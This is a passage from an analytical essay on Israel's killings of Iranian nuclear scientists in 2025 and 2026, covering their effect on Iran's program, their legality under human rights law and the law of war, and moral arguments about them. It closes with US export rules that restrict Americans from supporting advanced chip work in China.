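The institute thought Iran had coped with the earlier killings in the long run, but it expects a much slower recovery this time, partly because of the number of dead and partly because potential recruits may be scared off. During the war, Israel used social media to warn a far larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards and safety to Iranians who informed on secret nuclear work. A young physicist considering such a project would have to fear both Israel and his own colleagues. If enough people refuse to join, Iran will have fewer and probably weaker candidates to train, however good its remaining teachers are.

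Israel also destroyed records. The institute says the strikes hit a copy of the nuclear archive in the basement of what was apparently SPND's headquarters, along with laboratories that probably held data. Successors can relearn part of the work from documents, and experienced scientists can reconstruct part of a lost document, so losing both scientists and documents does more harm than losing either alone. But Iran evidently still had a copy of the archive after Israeli agents emptied the Tehran warehouse in 2018, and it may have others.

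Finally, the institute argues that because the program feared leaks, probably only a few people understood the latest work and how its separate parts were meant to fit together. If those people are dead and had no deputies, they were the hardest kind of specialist to replace. This is plausible but unproven, because the same secrecy keeps outsiders from learning who had the knowledge.

The institute disputes the common remark that knowledge cannot be destroyed, answering that people have often forgotten, lost or suppressed it. MacKenzie and Spinardi would agree in principle, but Al Majalla points out that their idea of uninventing the bomb requires a generation-long break in design work, with nobody passing on the skill. Al Majalla accepts that Israel has set Iran back by years, but doubts that Israel has achieved such a break or could.

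Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, who had an interest in presenting the operation as a success, told the Associated Press that the killings would make it "almost" impossible for Iran to build a weapon from whatever material and equipment had survived. He said the program had been set back "by quite a number of years". Independent analysts in the same report thought the killings could only delay the program, because others could replace the dead scientists.

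### Replacements, deputies and hiding places

Iranian officials immediately said that the dead scientists could be replaced. One told the Tasnim news agency, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards, that "hundreds of nuclear scientists" could take over. The president of Shahid Beheshti University acknowledged that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill, but said the university could fill it. Press TV's *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026) shows Iran's Atomic Energy Organization repeating the officials' claim fifteen months later. A government under attack would say this whether or not it was true, but the university president's admission of a gap makes his confidence somewhat more believable.

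The Telegraph's August 2025 report gave more specific evidence, parts of which several outlets relayed. Israel Hayom's *Iran attempts to hide surviving nuclear scientists from Israel* (2025) repeats the claim that every key scientist had at least one deputy. NDTV's *Dead Men Walking* says Israeli sources feared that experts on explosives, neutron physics and warhead design had already taken over from their dead colleagues at SPND. These accounts all rely on the Telegraph report, which cited an unnamed Iranian official and Israeli experts, so they do not confirm one another. Still, the Israelis had no evident reason to exaggerate Iran's preparations, unless they wanted to justify further attacks.

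Israel reportedly had a list of about 100 surviving scientists. If the list included every survivor who mattered, Israel had killed about a tenth of the original group if the death toll was 11, or nearly a quarter if it was just over 30. The institute would answer that those killed were the most capable. Jordan and Whitlark thought there might be thousands more scientists in Iran, though most would not have worked on weapons.

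Iran first responded by hiding the surviving scientists. Ynetnews' *Dead men walking* says that Iran had moved most of them and their families to safe houses in Tehran or villas in cities on the northern coast, and that most no longer taught. People with no connection to the nuclear program took over their classes. One unit of the Revolutionary Guards had protected the scientists before the war, but several agencies now shared the job because the authorities no longer trusted a single agency with it. According to Avaz, officials asked each scientist whether he still trusted his bodyguards, and replaced them if he said no.

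These measures protect scientists but may damage the program. Scientists who can no longer teach cannot choose and train students as Abbasi and Tehranchi did, though a hidden team might still train a few deputies. Iran also executed at least one scientist itself. In early August 2025 it hanged Roozbeh Vadi, who had worked at an important nuclear site, for allegedly giving Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues. The charge is uncertain because Iran has extracted false confessions in such cases before, but the execution gave scientists another reason to avoid secret work.

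There is little sign that fear alone made the surviving scientists stop their work. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence's strategic division, said the survivors had seen what happened to their colleagues and still supported the government. Ronen Solomon, an Israeli intelligence analyst, thought they were adapting a missile to carry a nuclear warhead. Both are the opinions of Israelis who could not interview the scientists.

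The killings also strengthened calls for a bomb. At a funeral for the victims, Seddighi Saber's brother urged Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons, and to reconsider its policy on them. He said Iran could have built a bomb within two years if it had wanted one. He does not make policy, but his speech fits Jordan and Whitlark's warning that attacks can increase a state's desire for nuclear weapons.

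### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Their first strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND.

*Before winding down the war*, an April 2026 CNN report by Salem and Shalev, describes the deaths of less prominent people. In late March, mourners in a small northern city buried Mohammad Reza Kia, whose mother said he had died in an attack. The reporters found almost nothing about him except a few research papers and a record of his doctoral studies in nuclear engineering at Amirkabir University from 2010 to 2017. A few days after his funeral, a strike on a building 300 miles away killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, who ran research at SPND.

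An Israeli security source told the reporters that Israel was targeting scientists, libraries, archives and chemical laboratories, "and also the ranks that could replace them". Israel also bombed particular university departments, and iron and steel plants that might help Iran rebuild. Salem and Shalev write of "countless" dead scientists but give no total, so there is no count for 2026 comparable to those for June 2025.

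This policy differed from the previous summer's. Most of the people killed in 2025 had past work documented in the captured archive or on a sanctions list. Killing potential replacements depends on predicting what someone will do later. Outsiders cannot check whether Kia worked on weapons, was likely to start, or was a reactor engineer whom Israel misjudged. The chance of killing the wrong person rises as the targets become younger, because they have done less that could identify them.

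The policy makes military sense if the aim is delay. Iran coped with the killings of 2010 to 2012 partly because younger people could fill the empty posts. But the supply of younger people is large. In April 2025, two months before his death, Abbasi said that Iran taught and researched nuclear subjects throughout the country, not only at the Atomic Energy Organization. Israel could kill some of the likely successors and frighten others, but it could hardly reach everyone with a relevant degree.

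Israel's own account also suggests that the 2025 campaign did not stop the work. In March 2026 Israel bombed Minzadehei, an underground site near Tehran. The Israeli military said that Iran had moved much of its nuclear program there after the 2025 war and that a group of scientists was secretly working on what a weapon would require, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite photos show ‘significant’ renewed activity at Iranian nuclear site* (2026). If that is true, survivors had regrouped within nine months despite the threats. But Israel had reason to describe its target this way, and Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons.

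An Israeli commentator could therefore cite Minzadehei as evidence that Iran still had something to hide there, and an Iranian commentator could cite it as evidence that the killings had not worked.

### What Iran could still do

Fighting between Israel and Iran largely stopped with a truce in April 2026. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that Washington and Tehran announced a deal in June to halt the conflict. By October, however, their peace talks seemed to have stalled.

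The uranium is the best-known part of what remains. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent when the bombing began in June 2025, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. In March 2026 the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said that slightly more than 200 kilograms were probably still in the tunnels at Isfahan and some at Natanz. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites a more detailed estimate by the institute, which puts 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan and perhaps as much as 80 at Fordow. Iran has not told the agency how much survived and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In October 2026 it was not known to be enriching any uranium, but nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it still had.

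Analysts differ on whether Iran could still build a nuclear weapon. Shortly after the 2025 war, the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (2025) said it was unclear whether Iran still had the knowledge or facilities to build even a basic one. In April 2026, Nicole Grajewski, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, told CNN that Iran had enough uranium and accumulated knowledge for a simple bomb, and that a rapid effort after the war could produce one within one to two years if its leaders chose to build it.

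Her estimate assumes a crude design, which would need much less of the explosives expertise that six of the eleven men had. Iran could not put such a bomb on a missile and would have to use an aircraft or something more primitive. The killings may therefore have set back Iran's ability to build a missile warhead more than its ability to build a crude bomb.

By the summer many experts thought the setback was limited. "The capability is largely still there," Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times. Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for more than four decades, says in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that Iran has all the personnel and knowledge it needs and most, if not all, of the equipment. He agrees that the attacks caused a substantial delay but is not sure it will last more than another two or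 three years.

About a year and a half after the first strikes, Avner Vilan, a former senior official in Israel's defense establishment, dismissed claims that the wars had set Iran back for generations. In Israel National News' *Where did another enrichment site in Iran come from?*, he described Iran as "still dangerously close" to being able to develop nuclear weapons. He was writing about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had reported to the IAEA one day before the 2025 war, and whose condition nobody outside the country knows. Agahi, writing in October 2026, likewise thought that killing experts might slow the work for a while without removing the system that had trained them.

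Some of these judgments disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Grajewski estimated how long Iran would need to build a simple bomb once it decided to, Asculai estimated the delay caused by all the damage combined, and Zarka forecast the effect of the killings. Zarka's forecast is the most optimistic from Israel's point of view, and the Israeli experts who spoke after the second war did not share it.

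Satellite images offer some evidence of rebuilding. In early October 2026, the institute reported regular traffic, cleared rubble and hillside repairs at Minzadehei. It thought Iran might be trying to restore its ability to develop weapons there. Ynetnews' *Satellite images reveal renewed activity at nuclear site Israel struck in Iran* (2026) adds that earthworks were under way in an area Israel had hit in March. Parked cars and trucks show that people have returned, but not whether they are physicists or builders, or how skilled they are.

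By the end of November 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei had ordered an overhaul of Iran's intelligence system, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran’s Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei orders shake-up of intelligence system*. Israel had killed the intelligence minister in March, and nobody had replaced him. The overhaul may eventually make scientists safer, but the long vacancy suggests Iran was slow to fix the weakness that had exposed them.

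### Experts who might leave

Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned in the spring of 2026 that Iranian scientists might be willing to sell their expertise to states or armed groups that wanted nuclear weapons. She thought the risk of nuclear terrorism or a black market in nuclear material was low for the time being, but told Fox News it would rise if the Iranian government collapsed or the war caused serious internal instability.

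The warning recalls Western fears about Soviet scientists in 1992, but Iran has far fewer specialists, and as far as anyone knows they have not lost their salaries. Many have strong loyalties, as Soviet scientists did. But Israel has told them that they may die if they carry on, and their own government has hanged a colleague as a spy. Israeli experts said in 2025 that the survivors had to choose between continuing under threat and finding a new career. Nobody was offering them help comparable to the civilian grants that the science centers had offered in Moscow and Kyiv.

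Agahi uses the Soviet programs as a model for dealing with the knowledge that survives in Iran. Copying them would require the consent of a government that says it has no weapons scientists, and probably an end to the attacks. An Iranian scientist would be unlikely to put his name and experience on a grant application while Israel keeps a list of people it may kill.

### Why nobody can separate the killings from the bombing

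Even a good estimate of Iran's total delay would not show how much of it came from the killings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* lists other targets that Israel and the United States hit in the same twelve days, including the enrichment plants, a centrifuge factory at Karaj, the former and new headquarters of SPND, and an old weapons site that had recently shown signs of activity. Jim Lamson, the former CIA analyst, counted at least 11 weaponization-related sites hit since 2024, including several research universities, so explosives experts who survived may have had no laboratory to go back to.

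How much the killings delayed an Iranian bomb depends on how long Iran needs to rebuild its laboratories, train successors and reach its buried uranium, and nobody outside Iran knows these figures. If rebuilding and training each take two years and happen at the same time, serious work resumes after two years. Israel would have caused the same delay by only bombing the laboratories or only killing the scientists, so the delay can't be attributed to one attack rather than the other. If rebuilding takes only one year and training still takes two, the killings added a year. If Iran can't reach its uranium for three years, neither attack delayed a bomb.

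Inspectors can no longer count Iran's centrifuges as they did during the campaign of 2010 to 2012. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, says that the IAEA cannot demand to inspect bombed or threatened sites unless it condemns the attacks, according to UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites*. As Lamson says, the deaths and damage are easier to identify than their effects on Iran's capabilities and intentions.

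Uncertainty about Iran's intentions also makes it hard to judge what the killings achieved. If Iran has built no bomb by 2028, it may lack designers or equipment, or its leaders may have chosen not to build one. Iranian officials used to cite a religious ruling by Ali Khamenei against nuclear weapons when they denied wanting them, but he was killed in the 2026 war. His successor may see more need for a bomb, or may fear that work on one would bring more airstrikes.

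The best evidence would come from the surviving scientists, who know which skills the program has lost and whether their deputies have learned them. But Iran had refused some interviews with its scientists even before the wars, and it has since hidden most of the survivors.

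## Whether killing a weapons scientist can be lawful or justified

Nobody outside Iran knows how long the killings of its scientists delayed a bomb, and even a good estimate would not show that Israel had the right to kill them. Legality depends largely on whether the two states were at war at the time. A state at war may kill enemy soldiers without warning, but killing them in peacetime is ordinarily murder.

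### Killing in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. A government that sends agents to kill someone abroad therefore needs one of these exceptions or the consent of the country where the killing takes place. Some lawyers think a single covert killing is too small to count as a use of force, but they would still call it a violation of the other state's sovereignty.

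Human rights law protects the scientist himself. Iran and Israel have both ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bans the "arbitrary" taking of life. Agnes Callamard was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions when Fakhrizadeh died in November 2020. Israel National News reports that she called his death murder and wrote that a targeted killing abroad, outside an armed conflict, violates both the right to life and the Charter's ban on force. That January, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Iraq, Callamard had explained that a government may kill intentionally only if this is strictly necessary to protect people from an imminent threat to life, and that the target's past acts are not enough.

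A weapons designer almost never poses an imminent threat in this sense. Before his work could kill anyone, other people would have to make the fissile material, build the bomb and decide to use it, and other governments could act at each step.

Special rapporteurs such as Callamard are independent experts whose opinions are not binding. Israel also maintains that the covenant does not apply to its actions outside its territory, though the UN committee supervising the covenant rejects this view. But the European Union also condemned the killing, calling it a "criminal act", according to Pomerantz (2020), in *Is Killing Iran’s Nuclear Scientists a War Crime?*. IBAHRI, the human rights institute of the International Bar Association, urged Iran to hold an open and independent investigation. Iran's government seemed unlikely to hold one, since it had already extracted at least one false confession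 over the earlier attacks.

In 1963, a Swiss court had already heard a version of the argument from national survival at the trial of Joseph Ben-Gal, the Israeli agent arrested in Basel. The court treated his fear for his country as a reason for a lighter sentence, not as a defense.

### When the rules of war apply

Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in *Operation “Rising Lion”* (2025), its official legal account of the June 2025 fighting, that Israel's attacks that month were part of a war that had been going on for years. Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, doubts this in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025). Iranian missiles and Israeli air strikes in October 2024 certainly amounted to an armed conflict, but more than six months without fighting followed, and Zwanenburg thinks that calling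 those months a war sets the threshold too low. He still concludes that the rules of war governed the June 13 attack from the first strike, because a large attack by one state on another begins an armed conflict at once.

The dispute therefore matters a great deal for the earlier killings but hardly at all for those of 2025. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann of Ruhr University Bochum write in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that Fakhrizadeh did his research as a member of the armed forces or a similar formation. If Israel and Iran were already at war in 2020, he was a lawful target. If they were not, Callamard's description of his death applies. Israel had been bombing Iranian forces in Syria by then, so the claim that the two countries were at war is less far-fetched for 2020 than for 2010.

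Whether Israel was entitled to start the fighting in June 2025 is a separate question from who was a lawful target. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026) explains that the same targeting rules bind both sides, whichever of them was wrong to fight. On Israel's entitlement to start the fighting, a group of UN experts rejected any claim of preventive self-defense against alleged nuclear proliferation, according to ReliefWeb, and international law scholars took the same view in a statement on Völkerrechtsblog. An Israel Democracy Institute essay also found no right to preventive self-defense, but it asked whether that was the right way to look at the operation and noted that France and Germany had reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

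Those rules sort people as follows.

| Person | When an attacker may aim at them |
|---|---|
| Member of the armed forces | At any time, unless captured, surrendering or out of action through wounds |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Only "for such time as" they take part |
| Any other civilian | Never, although their death may be lawful if it is incidental to an attack on a lawful target |

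The wording about civilians comes from Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but most lawyers regard this rule as customary law, which binds every state. The United States does not accept all of it as custom.

### Were SPND's scientists soldiers?

Israel does not claim that working for SPND made someone a member of Iran's armed forces. If it did, Israel could lawfully have attacked any SPND employee at any time during the war, regardless of their work. Israel's official account, as reprinted in JUSTICE (2026), a journal for Jewish lawyers, counts "military scientists" who served in the regular army or the emergency command as members of the armed forces. It lists SPND's nuclear scientists separately, as civilians who took a direct part in hostilities. The JUSTICE text also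 lists the bodies that Iranian law designates as armed forces: the Revolutionary Guards, the regular army, the emergency command and internal security. SPND, which belongs to the defense ministry, is not among them.

This seems right as a general rule, since defense ministries everywhere employ civilians. Someone at SPND could still hold a military post, so each person's status has to be assessed individually. Dumont and Budelmann found no confirmation that the scientists killed in 2025 belonged to the armed forces.

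### The Red Cross test

The legality of the killings therefore turns on direct participation in hostilities, which no treaty defines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held expert meetings over five years to clarify the term. The experts could not agree on several points, so in 2009 the ICRC published its own interpretation, which is influential but not binding. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three of these conditions:

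- **Harm.** The act is likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation.** The act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act is designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

A civilian physicist who designs the explosives for a nuclear warhead probably meets the condition on harm. The ICRC requires only that harm be likely. Michael Schmitt, who took part in the expert meetings and now holds a chair at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that an enemy's mere possession of a nuclear weapon would restrict what the other side could do. The physicist less clearly meets the condition if the government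 has not decided to build the weapon, as seems to have been the case in Iran.

The physicist also meets the belligerent nexus condition if he knows he is working on a weapon, but a colleague whose neutron research happens to be useful for one does not. The condition would also protect someone who worked only on radioactive medicines, as some Iranians say Amir Hossein Feghhi did.

Direct causation is much harder to show. The ICRC says the harm must follow in one causal step, and that scientific research and weapons design normally fail this condition unless they are done as an integral part of a specific military operation. Workers in an ammunition factory also fail it, so although an enemy may bomb the factory, it may not attack the workers on their way home.

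### The case that the killings were lawful

Schmitt thinks the ICRC's one-causal-step test is too narrow. At the meetings, he and other experts with military experience objected to applying it to people who assembled roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The ICRC considered those people protected except while planting or detonating the bombs. Schmitt saw making a bomb for use nearby within days as part of the attack. He would ask whether a person is indispensable to applying force against the enemy. In doubtful cases he would lean toward finding direct participation, to give civilians a reason to keep away from the fighting.

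He also points to a footnote in the ICRC's guidance, according to which some experts doubted whether protection could hold for a civilian whose expertise was of "very exceptional and potentially decisive value" to the outcome of a war. Their example was the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer who attended the same meetings, had gone further in 1990, arguing that scientists on projects such as radar and rockets were much closer to combatants than to civilians.

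Israel's official account follows the footnote closely. It says the SPND scientists all had "exceptional, necessary expertise" and were using it to develop and assemble weapons for use against Israel. Schmitt, who had only public information, wrote on June 18, 2025, that he leaned toward considering the attacks lawful but did not have enough facts to be sure.

### The case that they were unlawful

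Zwanenburg and Schmitt disagree about how much support there was at these meetings for an exception that would count specialists in decisive new weapons as taking a direct part in hostilities. When one expert raised the case of such specialists, several others insisted that there had been a consensus since the Second World War that neither arms workers nor nuclear weapons experts took a direct part, however valuable they were. Zwanenburg infers that most of the experts held this view, while Schmitt remembers a fair amount of support for the exception. The published records quote individual speakers and do not show which account is right.

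Zwanenburg adds that no scientist today matters as much to a weapons program as Robert Oppenheimer did eighty years ago, so the exception would not cover the Iranians even if it existed. Dumont and Budelmann call the American position a minority view. They conclude that deliberately killing these scientists was a war crime, and that their deaths could be lawful only if they were incidental to an attack on something else, such as a weapons laboratory. In a Persian-language article on the 2025 killings, Zarneshan objects that Israel's reading of the law is broad and one-sided, and contrasts Israel's claims with the IAEA's statements that it had no conclusive evidence of nuclear material going to weapons.

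UN investigators and rapporteurs also found that the killings appeared to break the rule against attacking civilians, according to ReliefWeb. Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, called the deaths of 14 scientists "unlawful killing" in a report covered by Iran International. The investigators and rapporteurs had no more access to Israel's intelligence than Schmitt did.

The case against such killings seems stronger. Schmitt's comparison with roadside bombs depends on the weapon being used soon and nearby, and an unfinished warhead that no government has ordered does not meet the first condition. The destruction a nuclear weapon can cause is a reason to want a wider rule, but few states have accepted one. His argument would be stronger if Israel published evidence that the men were assembling a bomb for planned use.

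The legal question also depends on whether the dead men were nearly irreplaceable, because the exception for decisive experts applies only if they were. Each government has given an account that suits its case. Israeli claims of a long setback imply that the men were nearly irreplaceable, and Iran denies it.

Israel's campaign of 2026 is harder to defend on any of these readings. Just Security's experts write that an attacker may not target future leaders before they take up a military role or join the fighting. By the same reasoning, an attacker may not target a nuclear engineer because he or she might one day replace a dead weapons designer.

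### Relatives killed at home

Most legal argument about the 2025 killings concerns the scientists, but many of the people who died with them had no possible connection to weapons. *Open Letter to the High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025), signed by academics, reports that 36 professors and students were killed in their homes during the twelve-day war, along with members of their families. The letter is advocacy, and its total includes people who were not nuclear specialists.

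On the last day of the war, Israel killed Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber and reportedly 15 other people, including relatives. If he was a civilian who was not taking a direct part in hostilities, the attack was unlawful, whatever the military gain. If he was a lawful target, his death does not count as civilian harm, but the other 15 deaths do, apart from any combatants among them. The attack was then unlawful if the civilian harm Israel expected was excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Israel also had to take feasible precautions, such as choosing a time or place where fewer people would die.

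The law sets no fixed ratio between lives lost and military advantage. It judges an attack by what the commander reasonably expected, not by the outcome, and Israel has not published what it expected. The advantage in this case was a delay to an Iranian bomb. If a shortage of usable uranium was already going to delay the bomb for longer than Seddighi Saber's absence would, his death delayed nothing, and the other 15 deaths would be very hard to justify. An Israeli planner might answer that nobody could be sure the shortage would last that long, and that a ceasefire would end the chance to kill him.

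A simpler objection is that the attackers could have taken more precautions to spare civilians. Striking the scientists at a weapons laboratory during the day would not have killed their children. But it might have killed more cleaners and junior staff, and scientists who feared an attack might have stayed away from the laboratory.

### Walzer and McMahan

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer separates people who make what soldiers need to fight from people who make what soldiers need to live. He argues that workers in a tank factory are partly like soldiers, so an enemy army may attack them if necessary, but only in the factory, where they are doing the work that threatens it. He thinks the enemy may not attack workers in a food plant, even though soldiers cannot fight without food.

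Inside the factory, Walzer's rule permits more than the law does, since it makes the workers themselves targets, but it clearly forbids killing them at home. A weapons designer is in the same category as the tank workers, so on this view Israel could attack him in SPND's laboratories but not in his apartment. Even if a designer carries his work in his head, he is not building anything at dinner, and testing explosives or measuring neutrons takes a laboratory.

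Walzer allows an exception, which he calls supreme emergency, when a danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, as he thought Nazi victory was for Britain in 1940. A nuclear attack on a small country would be terrible enough, but Iran had no bomb in June 2025, so the danger was not imminent in Walzer's sense.

In *Killing in War* (2009), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to attack because they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, not because of their uniform or workplace. A civilian can therefore be liable, while a soldier defending his country against aggression may not be. On this view, a physicist who knowingly designs a bomb for an unjust war bears more responsibility than a reluctant conscript who guards the gate.

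This seemingly strong defense of killing weapons scientists depends on facts that their governments' enemies usually don't know. A physicist's daily work is the same whether the bomb is meant for conquest, and so threatens unjust harm, or is meant only to deter invasion, and so may not. Iran had apparently not decided to build a weapon. McMahan also thinks that a person is liable to be killed only if killing him would help avert the threat, so a scientist whose deputy can replace him at once is not liable. And he wants the law to go on protecting civilians, because every side believes its own cause is just and would use a looser rule to kill people who were not responsible.

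### Tobey's argument against the killings

In the 2012 article that he updated after Fakhrizadeh's death, Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, wrote that the world would be more dangerous and less just if every nation felt free to kill foreigners who advanced their own country's military power. He distinguished weapons scientists from terrorists because the scientists pose no immediate threat of violence and are presumably obeying their country's laws. He thought they were not obviously legitimate targets unless their country was at war.

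His case rests mostly on consequences. He argued that the killings give a government an excuse to shut out inspectors, make its program more secretive, harden its negotiating position and invite revenge. He thought a prudent state would consider such killings only if it had solid evidence of a covert weapons program, faced an existential threat it could not deter, and had no credible hope of a diplomatic solution.

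Both recent campaigns look weak on Tobey's third condition. Fakhrizadeh was killed weeks after the election of an American president who hoped to revive the nuclear agreement, and in June 2025 American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the bombing began. Israel's leaders believed such talks would fail, and they may have been right, but the talks had not yet failed. Tobey expected such arguments to carry little weight, because a government that feared nuclear attack would probably set law and ethics aside. He stressed that this was a prediction, not a defense.

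### Coercion and mistakes

Some weapons scientists are forced into their work, and few people would be willing to suffer what Hussein Shahristani did for refusing to work on an Iraqi bomb. Coercion makes no difference in law. Schmitt agrees with the ICRC that a scientist forced into weapons research can still be taking a direct part in hostilities, just as a conscripted soldier is still a lawful target. The ICRC would protect only someone who had no idea what the work was for.

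Morally, coercion should count for more. McMahan treats duress as a reason to think someone less responsible, and killing a less responsible person should be harder to justify. Hecker and Milani call all threats to Iranian scientists "morally indefensible", including threats from the Iranian government. Their position also protects people who willingly design weapons for an aggressive state, which makes it harder to accept as a general rule. But an attacker can rarely tell which scientists are coerced, and a scientist who refuses publicly may be imprisoned.

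Misidentification is a more common danger. If Israel had a 90 percent chance of correctly identifying each of the eleven men on its list, and the errors were independent, the chance that it was right about all eleven would have been about 31 percent. Its true accuracy may have been higher, since many of the men appeared in captured Iranian files.

The wartime American plot against Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, shows how experts can misjudge even someone they know. Tobey recounts that several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with or under Heisenberg and tended to overestimate his part in the German nuclear work. Heisenberg had given the Danish physicist Niels Bohr a sketch, probably of a reactor. General Leslie Groves took it as evidence of a bomb program, although Oppenheimer assured him that it did not show a workable weapon.

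In December 1944 an American officer, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with orders to kill him only if he heard evidence that Germany was close to an atomic bomb. Berg heard none and let him live. Had the orders required only that Heisenberg be famous and part of the German program, Berg would have killed a man who posed no nuclear threat.

### A state's own researchers

Any rule that lets one state kill another's weapons scientists also exposes its own scientists to the same treatment. The physicists who maintain American warheads work on weapons that already exist and could be used within the hour, so under Schmitt's approach killing them would be easier to justify than killing Iranians working on a bomb that had not been built. Iran could make the same argument about Israeli physicists, even though Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

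On June 15, 2025, two days after the killings began, Iranian missiles hit the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, one of Israel's leading research centers. They wrecked dozens of laboratories, many used for cancer and other biological research. The attack came in the middle of the night, when the campus was almost empty, and nobody there died. Many Israelis saw it as revenge for the killing of the scientists. Supporters of the attack pointed to the institute's links with Israel's defense industry.

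Those links would not make a cancer laboratory a lawful target. A building becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The same test applies to each Iranian university department that Israel bombed. Israel and Iran have each accused the other of attacking civilians, and Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also claims in *Brazen Attack on International Law* that Iran was acting in self-defense.

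Iran's attack on the Weizmann Institute makes it harder to dismiss the risk that a state that kills foreign scientists endangers its own. The attack does not prove that Israel's killings caused Iran to target scientists' workplaces, because Iran fired at many places in Israel and might have hit the institute anyway. A contributor to Physics World warned that the precedent would endanger scientists everywhere. Countries with large, open universities would have the most to lose, since their researchers publish under their own names, travel to conferences and work without guards.

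### Consent and harm in grants and interviews

Consent and harm are also the right standards for judging the gentler tools. A scientist in Moscow or Kyiv applied for a grant in his own name, knew what he would be paid and could decline. Poverty made it harder to decline, but the grant gave him a new option and took none away. The need for government approval limited consent more clearly, because scientists whose ministries kept them out could not accept a grant even if they wanted to.

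The grants carried some risk for everyone else because they could also preserve biological weapons skills. The recipients could not consent to that risk on others' behalf, so donors have a reason to insist on access to the institutes they fund.

Iraqis who took the State Department's stipends also did so voluntarily, but they risked being killed for it. Consent is not enough if the payer creates a danger and offers no protection from it. The department could have kept names secret and offered recipients and their families a way out of the country, although helping them leave would have worked against its aim of keeping them in Iraq.

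With interviews, by contrast, someone other than the scientist often controlled consent. Iraq's government had the duty to allow private interviews, and it could push its staff to attend or to refuse. Scientists risked punishment if they spoke and suspicion if they kept silent. A fair procedure would have let them bring a recorder or a trusted witness, kept their names out of the press, offered their families asylum before the questioning started, and not treated refusal as evidence of a hidden program. Recording might have made scientists less candid, but the IAEA's taped interviews had still been useful.

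Detaining weapons scientists is closer to killing them than to interviewing them. The Americans could release Huda Ammash when they turned out to be wrong about Iraq's weapons, but Mohammad Munim al-Izmerly had already died in their custody.

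## Controlling AI expertise: existing rules and limits of the nuclear comparison

The United States and China already restrict the people who design advanced chips and AI systems, though by much milder means than Israel or Saddam Hussein's Iraq used. Their rules limit whom an engineer may help, which colleagues may see certain technology and who may travel abroad. Some researchers want a stricter international agreement that borrows several tools from nuclear nonproliferation. Many specialists in AI governance would rather control computing chips, for much the same reason that nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium.

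### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The same rule required "US persons" to get a license before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China, according to the department's export control bureau, BIS (2022). The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. A US person needed the license even if the work involved no goods covered by American export rules, according to the law firm Covington (2022). This requirement took effect on October 12, five days after the rule came out (Steptoe, 2022).

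Companies reacted before they fully understood the rule. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, told its American employees to stop their research immediately, Fortune (2022) reported. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, told its staff in the United States to stop dealing with Chinese customers. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) describes chaotic meetings in which American toolmakers, their customers and officials tried to work out what the rule required. Meanwhile, the toolmakers pulled their support staff out of virtually every Chinese plant they served, according to a version of the article republished by WITA, a trade association.

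The Wall Street Journal counted more than 40 Americans in senior posts at Chinese chip companies. Under the American rule, they might have to resign or, in extreme cases, give up their citizenship to stay, according to RANE (2022), a risk analysis firm. In the 1960s, Shimon Peres wanted Austria to threaten its experts in Egypt with the loss of their citizenship, but Austria refused to compel anyone. The rule put Americans in a similar position without threatening to revoke their citizenship. The Journal's count does not show what these people decided.

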